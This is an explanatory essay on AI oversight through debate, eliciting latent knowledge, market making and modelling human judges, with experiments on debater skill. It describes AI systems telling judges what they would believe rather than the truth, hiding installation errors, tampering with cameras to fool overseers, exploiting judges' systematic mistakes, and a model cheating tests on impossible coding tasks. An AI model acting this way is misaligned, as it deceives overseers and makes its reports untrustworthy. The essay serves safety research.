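Debates work better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because their effects on the judge's log-odds add up. Each debater uses its strongest evidence first, and the judge's remaining error is the difference between the evidence the two sides have not yet presented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true side has ten arguments worth 0.4 each, the false side has two worth 1.0 each, and the judge starts at 50%. After two rounds, the judge gives the true side a 23% chance of being right. After five rounds the judge is back at 50%, and after ten the true side is at 88%. Here a short debate favours the side with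 a few strong arguments, even if the other side has more evidence in total.

### Ten facts and two kinds of judge

A similar but smaller example shows how much the outcome depends on the judge's interpretation of the evidence. Seven of ten facts are "yes" and the other three are "no". The judge has to decide whether at least six are "yes". In each round, each side reveals one fact that favours it, picking at random if it has several. The judge starts out thinking every fact is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

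After three rounds, the judge has seen three "yes" facts and three "no" facts. For the total to reach six "yes" facts, at least three of the four hidden facts must be "yes". A judge who treats the revealed facts as a random sample puts the chance of that at 5 in 16, or 31%. In the fourth round, the "no" side has no facts left to reveal and has to pass or mention something irrelevant. The judge's probability for the true answer rises to 50% after that round and to 75% after the fifth.

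| Rounds | "Yes" facts revealed | "No" facts revealed | Judge who treats facts as random | Judge who allows for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 36% | 38% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 34% | 37% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 31% | 36% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The most persuasive answer in a three-round debate is 0.31 on Kovařík and Carey's measure, although the truth is 1. If Alice truthfully answers 1 and Bob answers 0, Alice's reward is 0.31 minus 0.69, or −0.38. If she answers 0.31 instead, her reward is +0.31. Alice knows all ten facts, but she gets a higher reward by answering as if she knew only the six that the debate will reveal.

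The judge can improve on this by considering who chose the facts. Each side reveals a favourable fact whenever it has one, so three "no" facts from the "no" side show only that at least three exist, which the judge already expected. The judge's estimate therefore hardly moves for three rounds. In the fourth round, the "no" side's silence shows that there are exactly three "no" facts, so the other seven must be "yes". The judge is now certain, two rounds before the "yes" side could have proved its case by revealing six facts.

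Kovařík and Carey's judge updates on the facts but not on who picked them, which makes it easier to mislead. But the more sophisticated judge needs an accurate model of the debaters. If the "no" side passed because it had overlooked a fourth "no" fact, the judge's certainty would be unjustified. In ordinary language, a debater who has run out of points can also hide this by rewording an old one instead of passing.

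### Whether judges reward the right moves

A judge who simply picks the likelier answer can make even the prime-counting debate fail. In an easier version, the debaters add up a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Alice says that the total is 640. Bob says that it is 630, and that the two halves of the list come to 300 and 330. The judge can confirm that 300 and 330 make 630, but can't confirm the total for either half. If Alice says nothing more, Bob has no smaller claim of hers to attack, while she can attack either of his, so her best move may be to say as little as possible.

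The judge's trust in the debaters doesn't solve this. Early in training their claims deserve no trust, so the judge has no reason to believe Bob's subtotals. Late in training, if the first speaker nearly always tells the truth, the judge has little reason to listen to the second, which gives the first less reason to remain truthful. Even if Bob catches Alice in a false subtotal, an honest judge may still think her total is right.

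One solution is to have the judge follow rules instead of personal opinion. When the debaters disagree about a subtotal, the debate moves to that subtotal, and whoever wins there wins the whole debate. If nobody challenges a claim, the judge assumes its author could have defended it in the remaining turns. Under these rules, a debater who supports an answer beats one who refuses to, so Alice has to break her total into parts, and Bob can trace the error to a sum the judge can check.

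This rule restores the incentive that the theorem depends on, but it can make Alice lose for a small mistake that doesn't affect her answer. The judge must also decide how much weight to give an unchallenged claim, which depends on how much time the opponent had left to challenge it. If the opponent had no turns left, the judge can't infer anything from the lack of a challenge.

Irving and colleagues also point out that if only winning counts, a debater who is behind gains from taking risks, as Go players do when they start a large fight. The debater might search for a subtle argument that turns out to be correct, or might gamble on a lie. Graded scores would discourage risky moves that worsen the average result, but assigning them is harder for the judge than picking a winner.

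### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob knows which half of the range contains the error. A dishonest Alice can make an error much harder to find by supporting a false claim with a long chain of plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but Alice herself doesn't know which. Bob can't find it either, so the judge sees a detailed argument that Bob can't refute. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It can work even when the debaters are equally able, because writing such an argument can take far less computation than finding its flaw.

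The original theorem avoids this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules instead. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice can then challenge one of his estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

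Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and all of them have to be right. Bob suspects a mistake somewhere and gives every step a 99% chance of being correct. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she can't improve on his estimates. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion, even though Bob hasn't found the mistake.

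Bob can make the same estimates when Alice is honest and has a correct 100-step proof, and she then has the problem of showing that 99% is slightly too low. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates change a little. Long proofs with no room for error are unstable, though Alice may be able to find a different argument for the same conclusion. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also leaves open whether debaters with realistic amounts of computing power could play these roles.

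*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes another protocol in which Bob doesn't need to know which claims are false. He only has to understand the argument well enough to pick claims that matter to its conclusion. The ten facts illustrate why this might be enough. Suppose Alice names seven facts as "yes" when at most five of the ten are. At least two of her claims must be false, so if Bob picks one of the seven at random for checking, he has at least a two-in-seven chance of exposing her. By contrast, in a 100-step proof with one false step, checking a step at random has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding it.

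The paper measures this difficulty by fractional block sensitivity, which is 3.5 for Alice's seven facts and 100 for the proof. In both cases, this is the average number of random checks Bob would need in the worst case. The paper proves that this measure determines which problems its kind of debate can settle efficiently. Its proof that debate can do no better assumes that the debaters can only ask the judge questions and read the answers. A protocol that used a description of how the judge reasons might do better, as happened in the theory of interactive proofs.

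### Judges who make the same mistake every time

In all of these protocols, a person eventually answers a small question, and the outcome depends on that answer. Suppose the judge of the prime-counting debate believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 times 13. If Alice knows this, she can state a total that is one too high and give correct counts for every part of the range except the parts that contain 91. Bob correctly identifies the false half each time, and after about 40 splits the debate reaches 91. The judge says that 91 is prime, so Alice wins, even though Bob made no mistakes and the judge might be right about every other number below a trillion.

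Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a general argument of this kind in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also consider it crucial to test how judges perform on the worst claims a dishonest debater could steer them towards, and not only how they perform on average. The example of 91 shows why average performance is a poor guide. Narrowing a debate to one small question makes it efficient, but it also lets a liar who models the judge choose the question.

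Notation helps separate this from ordinary carelessness. Let X be the set of small questions a person might have to answer and Y the set of possible answers. The person is then a function H: X→ΔY, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, because people don't always answer the same way. Debate is a shortcut for a full procedure M, which would ask the person every relevant question and combine the answers into a result, M(H). Debate can be trusted only if M(H) is safe even with all of H's mistakes in it.

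Random mistakes are fairly easy to correct. If H answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, M can ask five times and take the majority answer, which will be right 94% of the time. But if H is wrong about a particular question 80% of the time, the majority answer will be wrong 94% of the time. M would have to reach its conclusion through other questions, but it isn't told which ones to avoid.

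One proposed solution assumes that H is systematically wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule H's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total, and Alice wins only if her argument holds whichever answers he overrules. Suppose the ten facts are ten questions for H, and Alice has seven "yes" answers and needs six. If ε is 10%, Bob can overturn one of them and she still wins. If ε is 20%, he can overturn two, and she loses even though she is right.

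In the prime-counting debate, Bob could now overrule the judge about 91 and defeat the lie. But he could also overrule the judge about 97, which is prime, and defeat an honest Alice, so no exact total would survive. Alice could still defend a looser claim, such as that there are at least a certain number of primes. The rule therefore protects against errors, but it prevents true answers from winning if they depend on every judgement being right. It works worst for questions that depend on only a few judgements, because Bob can use his whole allowance on them.

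The value of ε also depends on which questions it covers. A judge may be wrong about 1% of the questions that people normally ask, but about nearly all the questions that trained debaters ask, if the debaters have learned to steer towards that 1%. The better a debater's model of the judge, the larger this difference can be. Researchers could instead define ε over the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can record, but they would still need to find out how often the judge is wrong about them.

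Measuring the judge's real error rate is difficult because many of the questions have no answer key. Researchers could give a sample of the questions to a larger team with more expertise and more time, and count how often the original judge disagreed with the team. This would miss any mistake that the team shares with the judge. Or they could raise ε until debates stop producing useful answers, and then lower it a little. That would give the most cautious setting that still produces useful answers, but the judge's real error rate could be higher.

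## The argument that AI systems will report what the judge would believe

The case for debate relies on an opponent who exposes false answers. Without one, a system rewarded by a judge can succeed either by answering from what it knows or by predicting what the judge would conclude and saying that. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that training could produce a system that always gives the answer it predicts the judge would reach. Such a system would be wrong wherever the judge was, even if it had the information to answer correctly.

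### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault full of devices too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a possible plan. People rate the predicted footage, and the system chooses a plan whose footage they would like.

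A plan that keeps the diamond safe produces good footage, but so does a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage from the second plan, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so it has the information that the diamond is gone. The researchers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

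The reporter would be trained on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Two very different kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the judge concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
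|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a picture, and the judge overlooks its visible edge | Still there | Gone | Still there |
| A thief leaves a perfect picture | Still there | Gone | Still there |

If the third case occurs in training, the judge marks the direct translator's answer wrong and the human simulator's answer right. If it never occurs, both reporters get full marks, and their answers differ only after training, when the system finds plans that fool people.

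### Why predicting the judge can earn more

The same argument applies to any system that a judge's verdict rewards:

1. The reward for an answer depends on whether the judge agrees with it.
2. Where the judge is right, the truth and the judge's conclusion are the same, so reporting either earns the reward.
3. Where the judge is wrong, only the judge's conclusion earns the reward.
4. A system that predicts the judge perfectly therefore never earns less than one that reports the truth, and earns more if the judge makes any mistakes in training.
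5. Training favours whatever earns more, and if two methods earn the same, it favours whichever is easier to learn.
6. Training will therefore tend to produce a system that simulates the judge, unless the judge makes no mistakes in training and reporting the truth is easier to learn.

The fourth step assumes that the system predicts the judge perfectly, which no real system does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge is right on 95% of the training questions and the system knows all the answers. Reporting the truth then earns the reward 95% of the time, while simulating the judge earns it as often as the system predicts the judge correctly. A system that predicts the judge correctly 90% of the time does better by reporting the truth, but one that does so 98% of the time does better by simulating the judge. Improving the system's model of the judge can therefore make simulation the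 better strategy, even if the system's knowledge of the questions stays the same.

Combining the two strategies can help a system before it becomes good at predicting the judge. If it can predict even a fifth of the judge's mistakes, it can go along with those, tell the truth otherwise, and earn the reward 96% of the time. The system gains less this way when the judge is more careful.

### When simulating the judge is easier to learn

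Christiano and colleagues mostly set the judge's mistakes aside and ask what happens if every training answer is correct. Two reporters would then earn equal rewards, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which one training would produce. They look for any plausible case in which a training scheme would produce the human simulator, and reject the scheme if they find one. This gives them a list of ways that training could fail, but no estimate of how often it would. Christiano put the chance that some scheme works in every case at perhaps 50%.

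Penalising complex reporters could favour the human simulator over the direct translator as predictors become more powerful. A simulator needs a complete model of how people reason about what they see, while a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary's length depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor tracks objects, finding the diamond is a short look-up, but if it tracks atoms or fields, the entry for "diamond" could be enormous. Making the predictor more powerful can therefore lengthen the dictionary without making people any harder to simulate.

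Penalising slow reporters is more promising. The simulator has to reason through the whole scene as a person would, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This advantage might last as predictors grow. The penalty would help only if the training questions were hard enough to make simulating a person slow, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build such a set.

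Developers could also reward reporters for answering early in the predictor's calculations. The predictor works out that a thief has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter could answer before one that reports what the judge would believe. But suppose the thief starts by disabling the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, the predictor can work out that the judge will never believe in a theft, but not yet whether one will happen. A reporter that reports what the judge would believe can then answer "still there" sooner than an honest one can answer.

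Another option is to compare a reporter's answers across similar cases. If it mentions tampering only when a person could see signs of it, it is probably simulating a person. However, a reporter might learn to keep its false stories consistent, and nobody knows whether this would take more computation than answering honestly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar problem with rewarding reporters for varied answers. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that a person would find compatible with the footage.

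A better model of the judge makes simulation easier to learn as well as more rewarding. A language model learns a great deal about how people reason before any judge rates its answers, so it may already have much of what a human simulator needs. The same training might also make translation easier, if learning from human writing leads the model to use human concepts. Christiano and colleagues think this is possible, but worry that the concepts of more capable systems will become harder to recognise.

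### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Training can favour answers that fool the judge even if the system never simulates anyone. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about plans to have AI agents research how to make their successors safe. Much of this research involves judgements that people often get wrong, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the real world. If the agents are rewarded for human approval, training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch.

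Suppose an agent's work contains 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 100 mistakes in total and miss 100. Training then removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, leaving 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones. Reviewers of the new work catch 18 mistakes and miss 82. They see 82% fewer mistakes than before, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%.

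Habits that happen to survive review are enough for this to happen, even if the agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and have no model of the reviewers. An agent that did have such a model could replace a mistake that reviewers would catch with one that they would miss, which could increase the number of missed mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be hard to spot for other reasons too. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Mistakes may also be correlated. If ten papers all conclude that a new system is safe, but all rely on the same wrong theory of how such systems behave, a reviewer who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

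As an example of current failures, Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks. These attempts were detected, so they are evidence that capable systems cheat, but not that undetected mistakes are getting worse. To measure undetected mistakes, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. Scientists often correct their mistakes through later experiments, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

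### Giving the judge more help

Both arguments depend on what the judge would miss, so one reply is to make sure the judge misses less. In the vault example, a person could operate the devices, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose there are a hundred ways to tamper with the camera, and the operator uses one that the viewers don't think of, so they conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates these viewers would then give the wrong answer in training. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, who checks for all hundred, would answer correctly in training and still be wrong about an attack that no person would think of.

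An opponent, a second AI system that can read the predictor, could help against those attacks by telling the judge about the picture in front of the camera. The judge could then send someone to look. A reporter that simulates the judge would have to predict what the judge believes after hearing this, which would be the truth. Simulating the judge would do no harm as long as the opponent could convey every fact that mattered.

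Christiano and colleagues assume that debate works as well as anyone hopes, and still find a case in which it fails. Discovering something by training a network to make predictions may take far fewer resources than finding an explanation that people can follow. For example, a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might need far more training than one that only predicts how proteins fold. Suppose the vault's AI system tampers with the camera by exploiting an effect in its transistors that nobody can explain within the training budget. The opponent can say that the diamond is gone, but it could say the same if the diamond were safe, and the judge couldn't tell which was true. A reporter that predicts what the judge would believe after hearing every available argument can therefore still give the wrong answer.

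Bowkis and colleagues raise a different problem. Debate works best when a claim depends on a chain of steps and the judge can check the one in dispute. A safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may share errors, and existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine them. Some of the smaller questions within an assessment will also remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Debate would still be useful if these questions were easier to judge than the original one, but nobody has shown that they are in safety research.

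### Market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, accepts that the system will predict the judge and tries to make it predict a better-informed one. The proposal trains a forecaster, which predicts the judge's final belief, and an adversary, which tries to change the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. The forecaster states the probability it expects the judge to give to "yes" at the end.
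2. The adversary, which can consult the forecaster, writes the argument that it expects to change this number most.
3. The forecaster reads the argument and makes a new forecast.
4. The two repeat this until the forecast stops changing or they run out of rounds.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability.
6. Training penalises the forecaster for the gap between its forecasts and the judge's final probability, and rewards the adversary for each change it causes.

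Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault. The footage looks normal, so the forecaster first predicts that the judge will end up 90% confident that it is. The adversary points out that the same fly crosses the picture every forty minutes, which suggests a recording, and the forecast drops to 15%. No other argument changes it, and the judge also ends at 15%. The first forecast was 75 points too high, so training adjusts the forecaster to account for the argument about the fly in advance and start lower. After training, the developers discard the adversary and use the forecaster to answer questions. Ideally, it gives the opinion the judge would reach after hearing every relevant argument, without anyone having to make those arguments.

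Hubinger compares this to a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price reflects how likely they think it is. If some traders can influence the outcome, a stable price means none of them can profit by doing so. Here the outcome is the judge's belief, and the traders influence it with arguments. The process can take in arguments for any answer, unlike a debate between two fixed positions.

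A stable forecast can still give the wrong answer. The traveller who will never believe in expedited passports will choose Alaska whatever the adversary says, and the forecaster will correctly predict that choice. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. As a partial safeguard, each argument comes with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, so that a later version of the adversary can question the copy and expose a lie.

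The adversary also has to ignore future rounds. Revealing the fly earns it 75 points, but if it planned ahead, it could then offer a false excuse that brings the forecast back to 90% and refute that excuse, earning 225 points in total. Hubinger proposes having the forecaster help check that neither system plans beyond the current round. This may be easier than checking a debater, which has to plan within a debate but not beyond it. Even so, the process might never settle. Once the forecaster anticipates every argument, the adversary earns nothing, and it may do better by choosing its arguments at random so that the forecaster can't predict them.

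A commenter on the proposal objects that the judge has to do more work in market making than in debate. If a list has 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time, as in the earlier example, debaters can narrow their dispute to a single addition in about ten rounds. In market making, the judge has to reach the total, which takes about a thousand additions. Hubinger answers that the adversary could quote the forecaster's own totals for shorter lists. The judge would then need a reason to trust those totals, and false claims can support each other. For example, "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8" are both false, but each implies the other. Such circular support is easy to prevent with lists, because a shorter list is clearly a simpler case, but many questions have no obvious simpler version.

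*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models, which trade claims until the price settles at their collective belief. Because the price reflects the models' beliefs rather than a prediction of a person's verdict, it helps only if the models trade on what they actually know.

### Overseers who model the judge

Supervisors can also use a model of the judge to correct the judge's feedback before training on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the judge sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if a program is missing from the log, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or may have failed and hidden the error. A judge who doesn't suspect this will rate a hidden failure above a visible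 one, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues analyze this kind of training, assuming that what happened completely determines what the judge sees. They prove that if the system that looks best to the judge isn't really the best one, it must do at least one of two things compared with the system that is: make the judge overestimate its work more, which they call deceptive inflation, or sacrifice real value so that the judge underestimates its work less, which they call overjustification. A PhD student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

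They then ask whether someone who knew exactly what the judge believed could work out what the judge values. Let G list the value of every possible course of events, and let B be a table of how likely the judge thinks each course of events is after each possible observation. The judge's ratings depend only on B·G, the average value given those beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, the ratings determine G, apart from an added constant, exactly when

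ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here im Γ contains every list of values that could come from adding up rewards step by step, and ker B contains every change to the values that leaves all the judge's averages unchanged. The condition means that any real difference in values shows up in the ratings.

The software example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Suppose the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely and rates the log at 5. The judge might value both cases at 5, or value one at 10 and the other at 0. Knowing the judge's beliefs doesn't settle which, and a system that guesses the judge prefers error messages off will keep switching them off.

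In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs produced it in three, one of them by luck. Lang and colleagues also prove that when their condition holds, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The larger difficulty is specifying those beliefs, because no real judge assigns a probability to every possible course of events.

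Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early experiment, people watching a simulated hand on video sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded it. An overseer who knew what the viewers believed could attribute the reward to grasping the ball rather than to what the hand actually did.

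For this to work in general, the judge's beliefs have to cover enough combinations of features. Write λ(ξ) for the features that are really present in a course of events ξ, and ε(o) for the features that the judge believes are present after an observation o. The overseer can recover the value of every course of events if

λ(ξ) ∈ span{ε(o)} for every possible ξ

which means that adding and subtracting multiples of the judge's beliefs can produce every real combination of features. If the overseer knows nothing else about the judge's values, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

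For example, suppose a judge gives a score of 1 when they believe the hand grasped the ball, and −2 when they believe it grasped and broke the ball. Subtracting the first score from the second gives breakage a value of −3. The overseer can then score a case in which the hand broke the ball without grasping it, even if no judge ever believed they saw one. If every judge who noticed a grasp also believed the ball had broken, the overseer couldn't separate the value of the grasp from the value of the breakage.

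An overseer is unlikely to know exactly which features a judge uses. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model is sufficient if it meets a similar completeness condition and can represent everything the true model can. They suggest building one from foundation models, large models trained on broad data, but have not tested this. The substitute also has to supply λ, the features actually present. In the vault example, λ must show that the diamond is gone. If the foundation model has learned to report what people would believe, it will give the same features for λ and ε, and the correction will change nothing.

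## Whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive, but if AI systems mainly learn to say what the judge would believe, accuracy should level off or fall. To test this without lengthy training, researchers make existing models more persuasive, often by keeping only their most convincing arguments, and measure judge accuracy at each level of persuasiveness.

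### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a system draws n candidate outputs and keeps the one that the judge, or a prediction of the judge, scores highest. Suppose the candidates come from a pool of N answers, ranked by the judge's score so that rank N is the highest. If the draws are random and can repeat, the chance of keeping the answer of rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n

Here (r/N)^n is the chance that no draw ranks above r. Subtracting the chance that every draw ranks below r leaves the cases in which the answer of rank r is the best one drawn. With a pool of four answers, the chances are:

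| Judge's ranking | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (r = 4) | 25% | 44% | 94% |
| r = 3 | 25% | 31% | 6% |
| r = 2 | 25% | 19% | 0.1% |
| Lowest (r = 1) | 25% | 6% | about 0% |

Choosing the answer the judge likes best can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which answer the judge ranks first. Suppose three of four possible answers are right, but the judge prefers the wrong one. If the system draws answers at random and keeps the judge's favorite, it is right 75% of the time with one draw, 56% with two and 6% with ten. If the judge ranked the wrong answer last instead, accuracy would be 94% with two draws and almost 100% with ten.

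With best-of-n, a debater also benefits from a model of the judge, even if it has none of its own, because the selector predicts how the judge will react to an argument before the judge sees it.

### Human debaters and GPT-4

The earliest of these comparisons used different debaters instead of selection. In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and had them argue about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. They then replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, but kept human judges for every session.

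With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Humans were the more skilful debaters, so greater skill went with higher accuracy in debate and lower accuracy in consultancy. Much of the difference in consultancy came from consultants who defended a wrong answer. Humans in that role fooled the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 only 13% of the time. GPT-4 also repeated itself more in debates, where about 35% of the text it quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people.

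With human debaters, the difference between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the differences between people and GPT-4 were not significant. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through, when the mix of participants had changed. The judges started with almost no opinion about the stories, so these results are weak evidence about judges with strong prior beliefs.

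Michael and colleagues read the human debates that judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had missed important evidence in 46% of them. More skill would presumably correct some of those mistakes, but it would also help the dishonest debater.

### A tournament of twenty debaters

In 2024, Khan and colleagues measured the effect of debaters' skill over a much wider range. They made 20 debaters from four language models. Some used best-of-n, with GPT-4-Turbo selecting among the candidate arguments, and others rewrote their arguments after criticism from another model. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo hadn't read the story.

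Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament between the debaters and used the results to give each an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for arguing true and false answers. Debaters had higher ratings when arguing for true answers, and the gap was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall.

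In consultancy the trend was reversed. As n increased, consultants with false answers gained more than consultants with true ones, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selection had more room to improve the defence of wrong ones. With the strongest debaters and consultants, which used best-of-16, the results were:

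| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

To test whether more skilled debaters also make human judges more accurate, the researchers had two weaker debaters each argue against a copy of itself in front of people. The human judges were less accurate than with the strongest debater, as expected, but they were about equally accurate with both weaker ones. LLM judges had rated those two 139 points apart, a larger gap than the one between the better of them and the strongest debater. People and LLM judges evidently differ in what persuades them, so selecting a debater to suit an LLM judge may bring smaller gains with people.

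Khan and colleagues repeated the selection with GPT-4-Base, a version of the model without the usual assistant training, but kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Verdicts were less accurate than when the selector shared the judge's preferences, and accuracy rose less with debater skill. This is some evidence that modelling the judge helps accuracy, but GPT-4-Base also tended to favour an answer because of its position, so it may have been a poor selector for any judge.

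Persuading the judge in this experiment largely meant finding the right passage. Stronger debaters used more quotations that the software could verify. Judges were less accurate when they saw only the arguments than when they saw both arguments and quotations, and they were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. The debaters' own prose was therefore helping the false side on balance. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, so a selector that picked better ones would help the honest debater. The same result would be harder to get for a question that no quotation can settle.

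### Judges who trust the consultant

Part of the difference between debate and consultancy in this study came from the LLM judge. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, which made it far too easy to exploit.

A judge that believes nearly every consultant can't be very accurate, because half of them defend false answers. If the judge sides with 90 out of 100 consultants, at least 40 of those 90 are defending false answers, so the judge can be right at most 60 times. Each further consultant it believes lowers that limit by one, so making consultants more persuasive lowers the judge's best possible accuracy, whatever they write. Debate has no such limit, because the judge has to disbelieve one of the two debaters. An over-trusting judge can therefore make consultancy look worse without affecting debate. This can't explain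 the whole contrast, since people were also ten points more accurate with debate.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with a better judge. Before they trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant had not yet been trained to persuade it. They trained the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments, which made its stated confidence match its accuracy more closely.

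The researchers also trained the debater, a small open model (Llama 3 8B), instead of only selecting its arguments. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. They then trained the debater to favor the kind of speech that had left the judge more confident in the debater's side. This training didn't require the correct answers. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

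A consultant trained in a similar way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with it 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end. The judge's accuracy in consultancy showed no clear trend. So with a calibrated judge, accuracy still rose as debaters became more skilled, but it no longer fell as consultants did.

The trained debater quoted almost twice as much from the story as it had before training, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been used in the training. GPT-4o ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

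However, the debaters' ability to answer each other explains little of debate's lead over consultancy. Averaged over training, judges were right in 68% of ordinary consultancies. When the researchers ran a consultancy for each answer and averaged the two verdicts, accuracy was 72%. It was 75% in double consultancy, where one judge saw both cases, and 77% in debate. So seeing the case for both answers added about seven points, and letting the speakers respond to each other added at most two more. Judges were also as accurate after single-turn debates, in which nobody can rebut anything, as after two-turn debates. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on refutation, so this experiment gives it little direct support, even though more persuasive debaters did make the judge more accurate.

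### Questions without an information gap

All of these experiments used the same reading test. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues looked for the same trend in nine sets of questions, six of which had no information gap. They rated five debaters, from the small model Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4.

On the reading tasks, better debaters again led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study. On the text questions without an information gap, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and their skill had no clear link to the judge's accuracy. The true side was still easier to argue, but its advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Skill probably matters more on the reading tasks because the judge can't read the story and depends on the debaters for every fact. On the other questions, the judge can read the whole question and ignore the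 debaters.

Best-of-4 made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro itself picked whichever of its four arguments seemed most persuasive, so the selector was less closely fitted to the weaker judges than Khan and colleagues' selector was to theirs. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues regard the result as a mildly bad sign for training, because best-of-n is meant to imitate training on a small scale.

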